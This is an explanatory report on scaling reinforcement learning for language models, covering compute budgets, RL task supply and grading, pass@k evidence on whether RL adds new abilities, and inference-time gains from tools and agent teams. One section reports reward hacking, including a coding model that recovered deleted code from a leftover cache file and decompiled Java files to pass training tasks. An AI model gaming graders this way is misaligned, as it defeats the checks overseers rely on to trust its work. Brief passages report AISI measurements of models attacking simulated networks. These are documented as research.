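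An equal split of compute between pretraining and RL has no special significance for how well RL works. Shen and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between the two in their chess models. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. If large language models behave similarly, labs will have reason to keep raising RL's share, though results from such small models can't show where that share would settle.

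### Why the early growth had to slow

RL compute could grow rapidly at first without adding much to total training compute, because it started small. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the total by 82%, and a third makes it 5.5 times as large. By then RL uses most of the training compute, and a lab can expand it only about as fast as it can expand training as a whole.

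OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, its first reasoning model, and released o3 four months after o1. In 2025, Epoch AI expected that growth at this pace would use up the available compute within perhaps a year and then slow to about fourfold a year, the growth rate of training compute overall. Growing tenfold every four months means three tenfold increases a year, while growing fourfold a year means 0.6 of a tenfold increase. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount to a model's score, the yearly gain from extra RL compute would fall to a fifth of its earlier size.

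On this view, the rise of RL gave AI progress a one-time boost that brought models to a given level some months early, and progress should then return to roughly its old pace. No such slowdown had appeared in overall scores by late 2026. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But base models were also improving over that period, so the contribution from RL compute may have slowed even though overall progress did not. As Epoch AI pointed out, better methods and data may also have driven much of the early progress, and those gains need not slow when growth in compute does.

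### How much a model can learn from a score

Ord's case against relying on RL begins with the amount of information it provides. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord compares it with pretraining. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that has already learned a lot can predict most of the next token, so during most of pretraining each token provides only about 3 bits of new information. In RL, a pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit for a whole attempt:

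pretraining: about 3 bits per token

RL with 10,000-token attempts: at most 1/10,000 = 0.0001 bits per token

RL with 1,000,000-token attempts: at most 0.000001 bits per token

The last two figures are 30,000 and 3 million times lower than the first. One bit is the most a score can carry, and it carries that much only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 5%, a score carries 0.29 bits on average. The gap also widens as labs train models on longer tasks.

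Ord acknowledges that these are limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn, and that some information is worth more than other information. Knowing whether a proof works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. RL may also need very little information if it mostly makes a model choose better among methods it already has. Picking one method out of 1,024 takes only 10 bits. Cheng and colleagues' 200-step mathematics run raised mathematics scores consistently with about 1.6 million attempts. Pass-or-fail grades for that many attempts would have provided at most 200 kilobytes of information.

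We therefore can't infer much from the calculation about how much RL can improve a particular skill. It does support Ord's narrower worry that RL produces deep ability in the areas a lab trains on but less of the broad, unplanned improvement that came with pretraining. Cheng and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the same mathematics training had opposite effects on their Qwen and Gemma models on many tasks outside mathematics and coding. Dubois is more optimistic and thinks that skills such as dealing with ambiguity carry over between fields once a model has them. But Dubois thinks models don't learn these skills by succeeding in competitions, because a competition problem supplies everything needed to solve it.

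### Ord's estimate of the returns

Ord also uses OpenAI's published charts to estimate how much RL improves performance. On the AIME mathematics competition, 100 times more RL training raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%, while letting the finished model reason for 100 times longer raised it from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in RL training therefore added about half as many points as a tenfold increase in reasoning time. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more RL training. A second chart, which includes o3, shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL training.

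Ord estimates that matching the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute, would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute. Earlier research suggests that about 1,000 times more inference compute gives a similar gain, and RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference. Labs had already scaled up RL by about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they started from almost nothing. Another millionfold increase is out of reach. Ord expected a further 10 or 100 times more RL to bring perhaps another jump or two in reasoning, after which cheap gains would end.

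In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that a few points on OpenAI's charts are weak evidence and that better methods can make the curve steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in compute, though the comparison used far less than OpenAI did. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the budget.

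The estimate is very sensitive to this slope. If better methods double the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, a lab needs half as many of them for the same gain, so a 10,000-fold increase becomes 100-fold and a millionfold increase becomes a thousandfold. A thousandfold increase would still be very expensive for a lab that already spends as much on RL as on pretraining. Ord is probably right that increasing compute alone has become a costly way to improve RL, but the millionfold figure is too uncertain to show that RL is close to its limit.

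### The supply of tasks

More compute helps little without suitable tasks. For an Epoch AI newsletter published in January 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build RL environments. An environment is the setting in which a model acts, such as a software project or a copy of a shopping website. A task adds an instruction and a grader, such as a request to fix a bug and tests that the repaired program must pass. Mathematics and coding tasks came first, and office tasks such as updating spreadsheets and filing reports are now growing.

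Interviewees mostly said a task costs $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product like Slack can cost $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, enough for 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. That is large for a new industry but small compared with OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research computing in 2026, so money is probably not the main constraint. Interviewees worried more about maintaining quality while managing a growing number of task writers.

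Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* explains why high-quality RL tasks are worth paying for. If a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each attempt uses 500,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $15, one training run costs $480 for that task. Five runs cost $2,400, which is more than the price of most tasks. Mechanize sells RL environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the estimate holds if its assumptions about attempt length and token price are right.

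Tasks also have to be the right difficulty, since GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same score. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. At 2%, a group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of including at least one success, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance. Hard tasks therefore need more attempts as well as longer ones. A lab might drop a task as too easy once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

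Reusing tasks helps for a while. *Learning from Less* (2026) describes earlier experiments on mathematics in which training up to 25 times on the same problems worked nearly as well as using new ones. But repetition does not make the problems harder, which matters as the model improves. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) reports that the model began to solve most of its training tasks during RL. Cursor responded by using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version and by making harder ones during the run. In one method, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, the model being trained has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests grade the result. A lab that has programs with good tests can produce many tasks this way.

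### Grading and long tasks

Many kinds of work can't be checked with tests the way a program can. Even in coding, several solutions may pass the tests while one is much easier to maintain. Labs can have another model grade answers against a list of criteria or choose the better of two answers. Dubois says OpenAI has applied RL well beyond problems with checkable answers, and sees no reason other fields can't follow mathematics and coding. But he says people who build models understand coding much better than, say, law, so they find it harder to tell what a legal model is doing wrong.

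More detailed grading also takes more compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes a single score for the final result as needing little compute but giving weak guidance. A model that checks each step of the reasoning gives more guidance but uses compute that could have gone to more attempts.

Detailed feedback is most valuable in long tasks, where one score may cover hundreds of thousands of tokens. Suppose a coding model calls a tool that does not exist, gets an error message, and still finishes the job. The final score hardly reflects the mistake. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities for its next action. It then trained the model to give similar probabilities without the hint. This supplies much more information than one bit per attempt,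 which weakens Ord's calculation for long tasks, where it is most pessimistic. But a person or another program has to notice the mistake and write a useful hint.

### Models that exploit flawed graders

RL rewards whatever gets a high score, including cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose one of eight attempts solves a coding task honestly, two pass by exploiting a flaw in the tests, and the other five fail. All three passing attempts get the same advantage, so the update encourages cheating twice as strongly as honest work. More compute then makes the model better at cheating. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as one of their main requirements, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

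Flaws in training tasks can be hard to foresee. In one of Composer 2.5's feature-removal tasks, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. In another case, it decompiled Java program files to reconstruct a third party's programming interface. A weaker model might have been unable to do either, so a task that one model couldn't exploit can become exploitable by the next. Labs therefore have to recheck old tasks as well as make new ones, and Cursor already uses AI agents to look for such cases.

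## Does reinforcement learning add abilities the base model lacks?

With enough compute, suitable tasks and sound graders, RL raises a model's scores. The model may have learned to do something new, or it may now do reliably what it used to manage only occasionally, which researchers call elicitation. The difference matters most to a lab with a frozen base model. If RL only elicits, progress ends once the model reliably solves every problem the base model could already solve occasionally. If RL also adds abilities, the model can use each one to learn others, and the gains could last much longer.

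### Pass@k

To tell the two apart, researchers let a model attempt each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model's pass@k on a test is the average of its pass@k on each problem. Suppose half the problems on a test are fairly hard and half are very hard. A base model solves the fairly hard ones on 20% of attempts and the very hard ones on 1%. After RL, it solves them on 90% and 0.1% of attempts, respectively.

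| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45.1% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 50.8% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 61.3% |

The RL-trained model scores more than four times as high as the base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but with 256 attempts, the base model solves nearly every problem in the test while the RL-trained model fails on more than a third.

RL can have this effect because making some answers more likely makes others less likely. On very hard problems, most groups of attempts contain no success to reinforce, and training on other problems can gradually make the model stop producing the rare correct solutions.

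### The evidence for a ceiling

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover on every benchmark they tried. In mathematics, they compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) to RL-trained versions of the same models. The RL-trained versions solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. They found the same pattern in coding and visual reasoning, though the starting models for those tests had already had some fine-tuning.

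In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26% to 43% while pass@256 fell. Changing the RL algorithm made little difference. With all six algorithms tested, the trained model's pass@1 stayed about 43 points below the base model's pass@256. However, training on worked solutions from a stronger model raised pass@k at every k, so the network could learn more than it had through RL.

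*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a more direct test on a small Qwen model. After RL, the model solved 29 school word problems that the base model had got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. The base model solved all 29 when it sampled 64 answers to each.

### Longer training and wider search

These RL runs may have been too short to produce new abilities. In its 2025 work on ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. NVIDIA reported lasting gains in what the model could solve on some difficult tasks and plateaus on others, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

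Four of ProRL's developers also worked on a less favourable follow-up, *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which gave the second version of ProRL and its starting model up to 16,384 attempts at each question, depending on the test. Both models solved 2,388 of the 3,404 questions, ProRL alone solved 48, the starting model alone solved 175, and neither solved 793. In one graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL's success rate on a single attempt was 96%, against 12% for the starting model, but both solved every question with 2,048 attempts. On a few other puzzles, an earlier version of ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested, so RL did expand what the model could solve in some cases. The starting model had already learned from the solutions of DeepSeek's much stronger R1, which may have left RL less to add.

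A model's pass@k can fall even as it learns to solve new problems, because it may get worse at others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that a model could not solve in 256 attempts before RL and finds that some became solvable during training. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256, while training on easier ones could lower it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, also found that hard problems did most to expand the range of problems a model could solve, but that long training on them made it forget easier ones.

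Sampling more answers to each problem can reduce the losses, because rare solutions then turn up more often. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training the ProRL model from step 3,000, when it had stopped improving, with 512 attempts per problem instead of 16. After 123 hours, its mathematics score had risen from 61.7 to 62.9 and its coding score from 52.0 to 53.5. With 16 attempts and slightly more time, the scores reached only 62.0 and 52.7. The plateau was therefore partly due to the training method, but using 32 times as many attempts per problem raised each score by only about a point more than training with 16 did.

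### Building new skills from old ones

A model that can perform two skills separately may be unable to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach this. They first taught a model separate functions that transform strings of characters, then used RL on problems that required applying one function to the result of another. The model learned to solve combinations that were not in its training data, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task whose separate steps the model could already perform. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. In a blog post on the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the evidence for a ceiling on what RL can add holds only for tasks the base model already does well.

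*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. A model fine-tuned on two-part algebra problems learned through RL to solve problems with three to five parts. When the fine-tuning covered only the separate skills, RL on the same problems produced no improvement.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile the two. Qu trained three small models on two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, so applying both to 12345 gives first 23451 and then 53451. The models mastered each operation separately. Some copies then saw 100 or 300 examples of the operations combined, and every copy received the same RL. The table shows pass@64 before and after RL:

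| Combined examples seen before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| 300 | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

Without combined examples, the two Qwen models never produced a correct solution, so RL had nothing to reinforce. Gemma also scored zero on the test, but Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for learning to start. Copies that had learned only the first operation and had seen at most 100 combined examples scored zero before and after RL.

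Qu sampled only 64 answers per problem, so more attempts might have narrowed the gap. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe sampled up to 1,024 in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). Their small model learned rules for shortening strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", so it could turn "bae" into "bc" and then into "a". The harder problems needed more of these steps than the model's 256-token limit allowed. During RL, the model learned to combine steps, for example going straight from "bae" to "a". On the two hardest levels, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, while the RL-trained model solved problems within 16.

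The team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on the simplification of logic circuits. At four levels where the step-by-step solution did not fit within the token limit, the RL-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits for each level within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The RL-trained model also used a shortcut that it had never needed in training, and applied it correctly on seven of nine circuits. The token limit accounts for part of the difficulty, and the starting model might have solved more circuits step by step with a higher limit. But the shorter method was new in practice, and it worked on circuits the model had not trained on.

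Results on more ordinary problems are mixed. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one is needed for the next. After RL on these pairs, models with 4 to 30 billion weights scored 10 to 29 points higher on chains of three problems than after RL on the original problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. RL taught models to solve larger puzzles and to use arrangements of steps they had not seen, though some lopsided arrangements stayed difficult. *OMEGA* (2025), however, found that RL improved separate mathematical skills but did not help a model combine greatest common divisors with polynomial roots, and accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero.

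### Lucky guesses

A high pass@k can overstate what a base model knows. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand. On this measure, an RL-trained Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024.

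Luck cannot explain the whole crossover, however. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school problems that it solved on fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. They also found the crossover in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass a set of tests. The automated judge may also have rejected untidy but valid reasoning, which would lower base models' scores in particular. Lucky guesses probably make base models look better in mathematics than they are, but many of their rare successes come from valid reasoning.

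### Leaked answers and random rewards

Some models' pretraining data appears to have included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular test, reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. On a newer test, neither model could do this for any problem.

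Memorised answers can make RL's contribution look larger or smaller than it is. RL may seem to teach mathematics when it only makes the model recall answers more reliably. Memorised answers also raise the base model's pass@k, which leaves less room to detect any ability RL adds.

Leaked answers may also explain why random rewards can raise scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that grading Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers at random during training raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct grading. Random grades carry no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model already had. Random grading did little for Llama and OLMo 2 or made them worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which Qwen could not have memorised,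 only correct grading produced steady gains, and these exceeded the base model's estimated limit.

Another possible explanation, besides recall, is that the limits RL places on each update favour habits a model already has, such as working through a problem in code. The input also matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes giving OLMo 2 random tokens in place of a problem during random-reward training. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Whatever the cause, a rising score on an old benchmark is poor evidence that RL has taught a Qwen model anything new.

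### From small models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion weights and short problems. Frontier labs use larger models, far more RL and long tasks that involve tools. Yue and colleagues suggest that RL might add more at a larger scale and with many turns of interaction with an environment. The losses may also shrink in stronger models. In the comparison by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, two models with 14 billion weights each lost only 23 of about 2,950 questions, though they gained 8 and 16. These models also had different training, so size may not be the reason.

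Outsiders can't easily repeat the test on frontier models, because labs seldom release the base models behind their leading products. It would also be expensive, since 1,024 attempts at a single long problem would cost $7,680 at Mechanize's assumed $7.50 per attempt.

In 2026, AI models settled several well-known mathematical problems that had been open for decades. No answers had been published for the models to recall, so memorisation cannot explain everything frontier models can do. These results do not show that RL added an ability the base model lacked, because a base model can also write text that nobody has written before, and the finished systems benefited from other training and a great deal of inference compute. But if a frontier base model does set a ceiling on what RL can achieve, that ceiling is above what mathematicians had already worked out, at least in some areas.

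The distinction between elicitation and new ability also becomes less useful for long problems. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out, a language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so in principle it could produce any solution. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A base model that gets each step right 80% of the time would succeed about once in 24 billion billion attempts. If RL raises the figure to 98%, the model succeeds about once in 57. The base model could already do each step, but in practice nobody could have obtained the whole proof from it.

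### How long RL on a fixed base could keep paying

Even if RL only elicits abilities the base model already has, it can improve a model a lot before reaching the ceiling those abilities set. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the remaining gap was about 43 points. Frontier labs have presumably closed much of the corresponding gap on short, easily graded problems, since some now use about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. RL probably has more room to improve performance on long tasks, because small errors accumulate over many steps.

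Progress beyond the base model's practical reach depends on finding occasional successes to reinforce. Repeated sampling soon takes a lot of compute, because a problem with a tenth of the success rate needs ten times as many attempts. Building up from easier problems takes much less. Suppose a model completes each step of a problem 10% of the time. It solves a four-step problem once in 10,000 attempts, but a two-step problem once in 100. If training on two-step problems raises its success rate to 90% per step, it will then solve 66% of the four-step problems. A lab can repeat this with longer problems as long as it can make suitable tasks and the skill carries over. OMEGA's results show that the skill does not always carry over.

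RL training can also remove rare solutions, which leaves later rounds with fewer successes to build on. Sampling more attempts per problem and using a better mix of easy and hard problems can slow this loss, but both use compute that could have gone to new tasks.

Missing knowledge is a harder limit, because a model is unlikely to discover a fact or technique it has never seen by trial and error. The copies that never learned the second operation in Qu's experiment illustrate this. Mid-training can fill such gaps without new pretraining. In the same experiment, 300 combined examples were enough for RL to start working even in copies that had never practised the second operation separately. A freeze on everything except RL would therefore limit capability gains much sooner than a freeze on pretraining alone.

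RL on a fixed base model could plausibly keep improving performance for several years in mathematics and programming, where labs can build hard problems from easier ones and grade the answers with little effort. That timescale is a judgement, because the experiments measure training steps and attempts, not years. The gains would probably run out much sooner in fields that depend on knowledge the base model never acquired, or where good graders are scarce.

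## Gains with fixed weights: longer reasoning, tools and teams of agents

If a lab stopped all training, including RL, it could still get more out of its finished models by letting them work for longer, running many copies at once, or improving the scaffold around them. These methods can achieve a lot when a program can check the result. But most of them cost more every time someone uses the model, and better scaffolds alone have added little to models that already had good post-training.

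### The first broad comparison

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put many such techniques on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. They sorted them into five kinds. The table gives an example of each, with the one-time cost as a share of pretraining compute:

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Cost per use |
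|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning GPT-3 to use a web browser | about 13 | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Prompting a model to reason step by step | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | Searching through many versions of a program | over 10 | none | 80 times |
| Choosing solutions | Training a checker to pick the best of 100 answers | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning a model on its own checked solutions | over 22 | 0.04% | unchanged |

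Davidson and colleagues used published results, not new experiments, to look for cases where a small model that used a technique beat a larger model without it. On school word problems, for example, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights and a checker beat one with 175 billion weights and no checker. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the checker's gain was equivalent to at least 26 times as much training compute. Where they found no such pair, they extrapolated. In one case, 200 times more compute had raised a mathematics score by 20 points, while a better-trained checker raised it by 8, so they estimated the gain at 200^(8/20), or about 8 times. Epoch AI, which took part in the study, summarises the typical gain as 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1% of the cost.

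These factors depend heavily on the benchmark. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, gained a factor of over 20 on arithmetic and factual questions but showed no gain in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. For a model fine-tuned on scientific papers, with its final answer chosen by a vote among its attempts, extrapolation gave a factor of 1.2 million on one mathematics test. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high. People who invent a technique also tend to publish the benchmarks on which it does best. The factors don't multiply when techniques are combined. Multiplying the factors of five techniques with a factor of 10 each would give 100,000, but Davidson and colleagues expect a much smaller combined gain.

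Several of these techniques also change the model's weights, so they couldn't be used if no weight changes were allowed. Labs have since built others into training. They now use RL to train models to reason step by step without a special prompt, and both mid-training and RL to train them to use tools. Fine-tuning a model on its own checked solutions was an early method similar to today's RL. A lab that has already trained a model to do these things can't gain much by adding the same techniques again outside training.

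Coding scores suggest that training can absorb some of the benefit of scaffolds. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. With Claude Opus 4.5, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code scored 76.8% and a far more elaborate one scored 77.6%. Training probably can't absorb every scaffold, however. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model that can perform each step of a scaffold's procedure may still be unable to represent the whole procedure by itself.

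### Longer reasoning

A model with more tokens to spend can try an approach, notice that it has failed and try another. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. These were the average gains:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Gain in points |
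|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software scores by about 25%, so most of the benefit came below the range in the table. On HealthBench, about 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. A model can run a program to see whether it works, but it has no similar way to test medical advice. The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points is less certain because it amounts to between one and two problems out of only 12.

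McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any answer the model submitted was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most benchmarks, so a user who needs a single answer would usually see a lower one.

The largest gains came in hacking tasks, where it is obvious whether a break-in has worked. AISI estimates that the best models' 80% time horizon on its short hacking tasks rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The software developer Simon Willison uses a public price for GPT-6 Astra equivalent to $50 per million output tokens. At that price, 50 million tokens would cost $2,500 if all were output tokens, and less if some were cheaper input tokens.

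In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, models attacked simulated company and industrial networks. Each tenfold increase in tokens added a similar amount to the models' progress, with gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens and no sign of a plateau. But McFadyen and colleagues later found that on the company network, the newest model they tested, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off before 100 million tokens, after completing most of the attack on average.

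### Many attempts and a fallible checker

Instead of one long attempt, a user can pay for many separate ones and keep the best. How well this works depends on how reliably someone or something can recognise a right answer. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A checker accepts a right answer with probability s and a wrong one with probability f, and the user submits the first answer it accepts. After up to n attempts, the chance of having submitted a right answer is

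P = ps/a × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ), where a = ps + (1 − p)f

Here a is the chance that the checker accepts any given attempt, and ps/a is the share of accepted answers that are right. The table compares a perfect checker with one that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones:

| Attempts | p = 10%, perfect checker | p = 10%, flawed checker | p = 1%, perfect checker | p = 1%, flawed checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
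| 1 | 10% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 5% | 4% |
| 20 | 88% | 63% | 18% | 11% |
| 100 | 100% | 67% | 63% | 15% |

With the perfect checker, P equals pass@n, and more attempts always help. With the flawed one, the chance of success never rises above 67% on the easier problem or 15% on the harder one, because more attempts also give the checker more chances to accept a wrong answer before a right one appears. On the harder problem, lowering f from 5% to 0.5% would raise the limit from 15% to 65%. A checker therefore has to be most reliable on the problems where the model is weakest. Real attempts are also less independent than this calculation assumes, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes and a set of tests that misses a bug once will miss it every time.

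Making many attempts and selecting the best can replace a lot of training when the checker is good. In a coding example from Davidson and colleagues' survey, a model with 300 million weights and a million attempts per problem beat a model with 9 billion weights and a thousand attempts, even though the larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. These are pass@k figures, so they depend on a perfect checker, which nobody has for most exam questions. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. This may be because newer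 models are better at noticing and fixing their own mistakes, so starting over discards useful work.

### Tools and stored memory

Tools can give a model information that no amount of reasoning would produce. In *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), Kim, Seo and colleagues had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite the scaffolds of fixed models. One of the tests was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. For a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original scaffold searched for the question itself twice, and in 128 attempts it never found the article on the producer, George Litto. The improved scaffold used the name from its first search in its second. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

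A better scaffold can't always make up for a weaker model. An 8-billion-weight Qwen model with an improved scaffold beat a 32-billion-weight version with the original scaffold on single attempts across all of HotpotQA, but it stayed behind on the hard questions. One search for a better scaffold produced 40 candidates, and none closed that gap.

Stored memory lets a model look up notes or examples when it needs them. In LawBench, a model has to decide which criminal charges fit a case. Kim and colleagues' improved scaffold built a memory from labelled cases and retrieved relevant ones for each new case. On single attempts, this raised the score of a model with 20 billion weights by 25 points, putting it 16 points above a model six times its size that had no such memory. Given 64 attempts at each case, the smaller model solved 56% of cases with the memory and 53% without it, while the larger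 model solved 60%. The memory mostly made the smaller model reliable on cases it could already solve occasionally, much as RL does in the pass@k studies. The improved scaffold also transferred badly to three other kinds of classification, where it solved fewer problems within 64 attempts than the original scaffold did.

One retrieval-based memory system in Davidson and colleagues' survey raised the cost of each use by less than 10%. Its benefit varied as widely as that of other tools, from a compute-equivalent gain of 43 on encyclopedia articles to almost no gain on two other datasets.

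### Thousands of agents on one problem

A scaffold can also run many agents that divide up a problem and exchange results. The best-known example is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. In September 2026, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few other problems. The Axios article *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents took part and that OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars.

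According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, the agents reached the solution after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On this problem alone, the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 for every message sent. At Astra's public price, those tokens would cost $6.5 million, and the 300 billion for all the problems would cost $15 million.

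Mathematics suits this approach because a proof checker like Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, so extra attempts remain useful. It is harder to say how much the number of agents contributed, because the model was also considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI published no comparison with a smaller team. A hundred agents might have found the proof in a few months, or might never have found it.

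Teams of agents help less on shorter tasks. METR uses a scaffold called Triframe, in which one agent gives advice, several propose the next action, and others rate the proposals. Preliminary results from METR (2026) suggest that GPT-5 does better with Triframe, while Claude Opus 4.5 does better with a simple loop of acting and looking at the result.

### Whether higher running costs bought recent progress

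Longer reasoning and larger teams make each task more expensive, so some of the apparent progress in AI may only reflect higher spending. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, tests this with a chart from METR that shows the time horizon each model reaches at different spending limits. Ord divides the limit by the time horizon to get an hourly cost, which can be compared with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer:

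| Model | Hourly cost at its cheapest or on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near its longest time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |

Models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that part of METR's trend comes from unsustainable growth in running costs. The chart covers few models, and Ord warns that its prices for OpenAI's reasoning models may be several times too high, because METR estimated them from the price of o1.

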